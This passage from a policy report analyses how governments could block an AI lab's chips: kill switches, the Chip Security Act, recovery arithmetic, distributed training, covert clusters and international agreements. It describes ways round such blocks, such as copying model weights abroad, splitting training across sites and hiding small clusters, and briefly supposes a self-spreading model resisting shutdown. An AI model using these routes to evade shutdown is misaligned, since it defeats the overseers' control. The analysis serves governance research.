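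Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can provide, which excludes older H100s. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give the company or the US government a way to stop a chip.

#### How long an off-switch would take to spread

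Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, plus another four years for the controls to spread widely enough. If the companies began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Rapid growth in computing would help, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and, from some date, every new chip has an off-switch. Even if no old chips were retired, those without the switch would fall to a third of total computing power after one year and 4% after three. But all the old chips would still exist, and a lab that bought enough of them could avoid the switch completely. The calculation also assumes that Chinese chipmakers would install the switch, and they have no reason to do that for the US government.

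### The Chip Security Act

The US is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The original Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible evidence that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

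The bill also came close to the idea of an off-switch. Within a year, the secretary would have had to study further security measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and consider whether each measure would make the chips slower or create new security holes. Any measures the secretary judged appropriate would have become compulsory within another two years.

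In later descriptions, the act's requirements are less strict. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible ways to track chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring. If exporters can choose among these, some may comply through inspections and paperwork, without adding any new technology to the chip.

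The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from the office of the act's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 9 December the act was in the House's final version of the bill but was not yet law, and Congress was on course to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

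Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly want to stop smuggling. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) argues that the act would make export controls more effective and keep American technology from China and other adversaries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The original bill also includes an argument that should appeal to exporters, which is that the US can safely allow larger shipments to more countries if it can check where its chips are.

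These are good arguments for location checks, whatever one thinks of kill switches. Foster, who co-sponsors the act, wants to go further. He plans a bill for 2027 that would bring American law much closer to an off-switch by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has argued publicly against kill switches since August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have them. He argued that a hidden way for the authorities to control a chip is also a weakness that hackers and hostile states can find. He accepted optional software that the customer controls but opposed mechanisms built into the hardware that work without the customer's consent.

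The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law makes a similar case against the Chip Security Act, citing the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government decrypt phone calls. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The flaw is an even better precedent for an off-switch than the Center suggests, because it let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. An AI chip's owner would have just as strong a reason to look for a way around its controls.

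The security argument is much stronger against kill commands and licences than against location checks. An attacker who breaks a licensing system may be able to stop thousands of hospitals, banks and laboratories at once, whereas breaking a location check lets them hide a chip or learn roughly where it is. Lawmakers could therefore reasonably accept Reber's argument and still vote for the act.

The industry's other objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. But Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software, so it can hardly argue that tracking is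 impossible. That instruction also blurs Reber's distinction, since the software is no longer optional for those customers.

### China and other buyers

China reacted to the idea of controllable chips before anyone had built one. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. Tom's Hardware later suggested that, since suspicion of tracking hardware had already made China wary, a legal requirement to include it might hurt Nvidia's business there. According to Parameter, Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities, and stopped domestic technology companies from buying its hardware after national security reviews.

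China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive. Whatever the motive, every Chinese lab that moves to Huawei's chips is out of reach of any control that Nvidia could build. The loss matters less if Congress bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, since an off-switch can't reach chips that Nvidia never sells there. It would matter more if buyers in the Gulf, India or Europe reacted the same way.

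Those buyers could object even if they didn't suspect a secret back door. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political, because many governments would not accept one country having the power to stop everyone's chips. A ministry that runs hospital records on American chips would have to trust every future American president with the switch. Washington might also bring it up in an unrelated dispute over trade or defence.

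Researchers have suggested sharing the power to disable chips, for example by requiring several governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out the details. Who could shut down the chips would depend on the voting rule. If renewing licences took the approval of all five governments in a group, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. If one approval were enough, all five would have to refuse. If three approvals were needed, it would take three refusals, so neither the US nor China alone could shut down the chips or keep them running. A foreign buyer might accept that arrangement, but the US would have to give up the unilateral control that makes an off-switch attractive to it.

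## What a lab can still do after the block

A block that takes away most of a lab's accelerators can delay its next big model by months or even years, but it will rarely stop every copy of the models the lab already has. This is because, by Barnett's estimate, training takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while inference needs only a single cluster of a few GPUs.

### Why training stops and inference leaks

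Suppose a lab has 1 million accelerators. Its next training run needs 100,000 of them for 90 days, and running one copy of its best finished model needs 40. If a government shuts off 99% of the accelerators, the lab has 10,000 left, and the training run would take about 900 days. But those 10,000 could run 250 copies of the finished model at full speed. If the government shuts off 99.9%, the training run would take almost 25 years, but the lab could still run 25 copies.

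The accelerators in a training run all work on one job, whereas each copy of a finished model runs independently. Twenty-five copies couldn't serve a billion users, so the block would still ruin the lab's business, but they might be enough to continue a cyberattack. They could also help the lab with its training problem because, as Barnett points out, a model that can automate AI research could rapidly improve training methods through inference alone.

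The lab also needs the model weights, which are easy to move. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The transfer would take a little over two hours over a 1-gigabit link. A well-prepared operator might stop the machines before either transfer finished, but officials should assume that the lab already has copies of the weights elsewhere. A lab that serves customers from several sites keeps the weights at each one. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints.

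Better preparation could make the leftover chips less useful. Barnett and colleagues list stronger security for model weights, which they think needs significant work, and models that run only on specific hardware, which have no working prototype. A copy of such a model would be useless on any other chips.

### How long a 70% loss lasts

A lab that loses 70% of its accelerators can still do the same training run, but it takes about 3.3 times as long (1 ÷ 0.3). A 90-day run would take 300 days.

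Better training methods gradually make up for the missing chips, at the 3-fold to 60-fold yearly rates that Barnett cites. The time until the lab can again train the same model in the original 90 days is:

years = ln(1 ÷ share of chips left) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

For a 70% loss, this gives about 13 months at the slow rate and three and a half months at the fast rate. The table extends the calculation to larger losses for the lab with 1 million accelerators.

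| Accelerators lost | Copies the rest could run | Time for the same training run | Recovery at 3-fold a year | Recovery at 60-fold a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 7,500 | 3.3 times as long | 13 months | 3.5 months |
| 90% | 2,500 | 10 times | 25 months | 7 months |
| 99% | 250 | 100 times | 50 months | 13 months |
| 99.9% | 25 | 1,000 times | 75 months | 20 months |

The recovery times assume that the lab gets no new chips, that it can use better methods as soon as anyone finds them, and that training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. They also assume that the lab cuts all its work equally, which a real lab wouldn't do. If a training run needs only 100,000 of the original million chips, a lab with 300,000 left could keep it going at full speed by dropping customers and experiments, provided enough of the remaining chips were where the run could use them. A government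 that wants to stop a particular run should therefore find the cluster running it, because a 70% cut that misses that cluster might not slow the run at all.

If the run needs the whole fleet, the lab also has to decide whether to start at once. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that training runs longer than about nine months are a mistake. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that a later run on better hardware and methods will overtake a run that is too long. For a lab whose hardware and budget are fixed, the longest run worth starting lasts 1 ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain) years. That is about 11 months at the slow rate, so the lab should start its 300-day run immediately. At the fast rate it is only three months, so the lab should wait about 108 days for better methods and then train for 89, finishing in less than 200 days.

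A lab that has regained its lost ground is still behind its rivals. If their methods also improve 3-fold a year and their hardware triples each year, after 13 months they can train a model with about 11 times as much effective computing as the blocked lab can. The blocked lab would have lost its place at the frontier, which might satisfy a government worried about that particular company, but not one worried about what a model of a given strength can do.

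The calculation leaves out staff, money, contracts and spare capacity abroad. Recovery would be slower if researchers left because the lab couldn't offer them chips, or if the lab lost its customers and struggled to pay the staff who stayed. It would also run out of money sooner if its contracts still obliged it to pay for idle machines. Spare capacity would speed recovery. If each year the lab could expand its remaining fleet 4.5-fold, as OpenAI did in 2025, and improve its methods 3-fold, it would recover from a 70% loss in less than six months instead of 13. A government that shuts off a lab's current chips therefore also needs to stop it from getting new ones.

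Some developers already build models with a small fraction of a leading lab's hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab that lost 90% of its chips would probably become a follower like them if it kept its staff and income. But followers can learn from what the leaders publish and sell, so their progress is a poor guide to what would happen if governments stopped every leading lab at once.

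### Moving abroad

The lab can move its staff and model weights across a border within a day, but if officials are guarding its accelerators, it has to find others.

A blocked lab could try to train abroad, where 28% of the world's AI computing power is located. That would be roughly 4.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But other customers are using much of it, and American companies own some of it and would have to obey an American order. Few known foreign sites could host a frontier training run. Huawei's site at Horinger might be big enough, but Huawei has its own uses for it. To stop the lab from training abroad, a government might need to persuade only a handful of owners and host states to turn it away.

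A government would have much more trouble blocking inference than training, since many countries have enough accelerators in ordinary data centres to run a copy of the lab's model. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

Relocation is a bigger problem for a government that hosts few chips. A lab blocked in Britain could move its training to the United States and might get better hardware there. An American block could delay training for much longer, even if both blocks initially reached every chip the lab was using.

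### Training across distant sites

A lab that loses its main cluster may still have smaller ones in several places. Normally it couldn't combine them for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange updates after every step and long-distance links are too slow. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their updates.

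Splitting a training run among several sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that using eight sites has the same effect as dividing the run's computing power by 1.5. A lab with 30% of its chips left, spread over eight sites, would therefore train about as fast as if it had 20% in one place. A run that took 90 days with all its chips would take 450 days, compared with 300 if the remaining chips were in one place. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a six-fold loss at 10,000 sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds that efficiency falls as a run uses more sites.

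Models trained over the internet are growing quickly. At the end of 2025 the largest had 8 to 40 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one with 72 billion that is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, though the comparisons are not fully controlled. DeepSeek's older V3 has 671 billion parameters, so Covenant is still small by frontier standards.

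Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. The computing used for such training had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, mainly because the groups doing it will struggle to gather enough chips. A blocked frontier lab would start with more money and chips than those groups, so its prospects are better.

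Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo is a version of distributed training for large companies. Groups of chips train independently and send updates to a central program, which doesn't wait for groups that have failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports performance comparable to standard training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one test trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

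The method could make a partial shutdown less effective. In ordinary training, losing one part of the cluster can stall the whole run. DeepMind simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year on average. A standard system that could drop failed groups did useful work only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for one with 16 independent groups. DeepMind designed the method for broken hardware, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the method would also help a lab whose run spanned several countries. In the earlier example of a lab with 20% of its chips in country B, B could halt a run that took place entirely on its territory but only slow one spread over all the lab's sites.

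Large companies have little reason to spread training across many sites before they have to. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Officials could easily find a dozen sites large enough for such a run, but would have difficulty getting several governments to act together.

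### Chips that nobody has on record

Officials can't block chips they don't know about. Barnett is especially concerned about smuggled chips, because they may not appear in the sales and financial records investigators normally use. Governments may add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a future ban, or by keeping them in military data centres where they won't let anyone count them.

The restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues say ended up in China would use more than 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as 1.15 million H100s. Together in one place, they would be more than enough for a frontier training run. Ansari cites an assessment that American export controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite documented re-exports through other countries. A control that stops most sales can still let through enough chips for one large project.

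A large cluster is much harder to hide than the purchase of its chips. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations over two years would require roughly 20,000 H100s, drawing about 32 megawatts. Satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 megawatts, so an unregistered site training such a model would run a serious risk of discovery long before it finished.

Small clusters are harder to find, but they still use a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power leaving its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than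 80%.

Parshall's method would be most useful for enforcing a lasting ban. It is designed to find secret training within two years, so it does not help officials who need to stop a running model today. It also does not cover sites that generate their own power, and it relies on data that foreign governments might not share.

### Models that no order can recall

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download and run. If a lab has done this, taking away all its accelerators does not affect the copies other people hold. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If the developer had shared it with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

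Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by blocking a closed lab. Since January 2026, the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Suppose the US shuts down a lab because its newest model is dangerously good at hacking. If the gap stays the same, somebody else will publish a model of similar overall ability about four months later. That model might be worse at hacking, since the index measures general ability, but a government shouldn't expect much more than four months of protection unless it also deals with open releases.

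The blocked lab can also build on a released model. According to research Ansari cites, adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A lab that had lost 99% of its chips could still adapt a model as large as those it used to train, in roughly the time the original training took, but it couldn't train a much stronger one from scratch.

The worst case is a model that spreads by itself, finding new machines and adapting when people try to stop it. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down global internet infrastructure and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics. Even these might fail, for instance because some data centres have shielding. Shutting the model down before it spreads would be far better.

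### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, an industry that depended on large numbers of specialised computers. Miners use these machines to perform vast numbers of simple calculations for a chance to earn new coins. Analysts measure the machines' combined speed, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of calculations per second. Hashrate figures show how much computing came back after the ban.

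| Date | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – |
| April 2021 | 46% | – |
| May 2021 | 44% | 70.9 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14% | – |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s |

The figures up to January 2022 come from the University of Cambridge. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the first two, and *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) gives those for May. China's share had already fallen a lot before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole decline.

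#### Where the machines went

After China banned Bitcoin mining, many owners shipped their machines abroad. Between the end of April and the end of August 2021, the US share of mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%, according to Rauchs. Part of this rise was arithmetic, because every other country's share grows when China's disappears. But world mining also recovered by 20% over July and August after falling 38%. The Cambridge researchers took this as a sign that some Chinese equipment was running again overseas, according to The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*.

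China's 2021 ban removed the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry from the country's official economy, and the rest of the world took about six months to replace it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the low point in global hashrate to 27 June 2021, at 57 EH/s. By 21 December hashrate had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record.

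Kazakhstan proved to be an unreliable new host for cryptocurrency miners. Mining there peaked in October 2021, before power failures and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government also raised taxes and began to act against unregistered operators. By mid-2026 the country was no longer among the top ten for mining. An AI lab that fled to the first country willing to take it could have similar problems.

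#### How much came back in secret

The Cambridge data show Chinese mining jumping from zero to 30 EH/s in a single month. The researchers doubted that anybody could have found or built so many hidden sites that quickly. They think it more likely that many miners kept running and hid their location during the first months of the ban. The reported zero was therefore probably wrong. By January 2022, China's estimated hashrate was about 56% of its May 2021 level.

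Covert mining has continued in China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some provinces were drawing miners back (GulfBase, 2025). The latest estimate, in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), ranks China third in the world, with a hashrate of 115 EH/s. That is 8% lower than a year earlier, partly because of enforcement in Xinjiang, but about 60% higher than just before the ban. Mining machines have become much faster since 2021, so the increase doesn't mean that China has more of them.

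The ban reduced China's share of mining to about a quarter of what it was in April 2021, but it failed to stop mining there, even though the Chinese state has unusually strong control over its companies and power grid. Physical damage had a sharper effect in Iran. Philpot reports that Iranian mining fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 made the electricity supply unstable, and that it has stayed near that level.

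#### Where the comparison fails

Bitcoin mining machines don't need fast links to each other, so an owner can split them between small hidden sites without losing any output. A frontier training run loses efficiency when it is split this way, and a big cluster is hard to hide. The Bitcoin case therefore makes a block on training look weaker than it would be.

It is a better guide to inference, since separate copies of a model don't need fast links between them either. If a government banned a model that many people already had, the same pattern might well follow, with visible use falling sharply and some use later resuming in secret.

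Who owns the chips also affects how easily they can be moved abroad. China had to deal with many miners who owned their machines, and many of those machines left the country. A government that blocks one lab deals with a single company, which usually rents its chips from a few large providers, and the government can order those providers to keep the chips where they are. But the miners took only months to find countries that would accept them, and a leading AI lab would be far more valuable to a host country.

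### What several states could add

If all the countries that host a lab's chips act together, the lab can't move its work from one to another. In the earlier example of a lab with 70%, 20% and 10% of its chips in three countries, a joint order would cover all the chips, even if a local company owned the ones in country B.

The US and China together host about 82% of the world's AI computing power. The remaining 18% would be roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Even a joint American and Chinese block would leave enough hardware elsewhere for a frontier lab, although the lab would have to outbid the current users. Barnett suggests building an agreement around the two countries and having each bring in its allies.

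The most detailed plan of this kind is the one that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As Rahman summarises its terms, member states would:

- ban the initial training of models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations
- allow but monitor training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations
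- ban further training of existing models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations
- register and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s

These limits are very strict. The ban on initial training would start at about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Sixteen H100s running at 34% of their peak speed would need almost six years to reach that threshold. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, warns that distributed training has weakened the protection and wants the agreement to also limit the memory of unregistered clusters.

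The agreement would also prolong the effect of a block by restricting research into more efficient training. Parshall reports that Rahman assumes efficiency would then improve by 50% a year, much less than Barnett's slowest estimate of 3-fold a year. At that rate, a lab that had lost 70% of its chips would need about three years to make up for the loss, instead of 13 months. The assumed rate is a guess about a system that doesn't exist, and it would be too low if researchers kept working in secret or AI systems did the research. Still, it shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, since no single government can slow progress on methods that researchers elsewhere keep publishing.

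#### Would rivals accept inspections?

The main objection is that rival states wouldn't let each other carry out inspections. Barnett agrees that inspections may be politically unacceptable at military data centres and secret research sites. Even a state with no secret programme would face this difficulty, because its rivals would want proof and might be convinced only by access to the places it most wants to protect.

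Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, are among the least mature. Physical inspection is ready now, but it is the tool rivals are most likely to refuse.

Barnett suggests relying partly on less intrusive evidence, such as satellite images, power infrastructure and supply chain records. This would probably reveal a secret data centre as large as today's leading ones, and might be enough for states that only wanted to prevent another huge training run. It would be less reassuring if much smaller clusters could train something dangerous, as they eventually will be able to if methods keep improving. Parshall thinks checking for hidden clusters in the US would, in many scenarios, take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the country's workplace safety inspectors make. A government could manage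 that at home, but it is hard to imagine China or the US letting the other's inspectors make thousands of visits a year to its businesses.

The objection is therefore strong against a lasting global halt, at least until leaders fear AI much more than they fear each other. It is weaker against a joint block on one company, because governments would only have to tell their own cloud providers to refuse a named customer, and nobody would need to enter a military base. Governments would still need a reason to cooperate, and they would probably have one if a system was attacking hospitals in several countries. But if Washington had shut down an American lab because it thought the lab reckless, a rival government might see a chance to acquire the lab's researchers and models.
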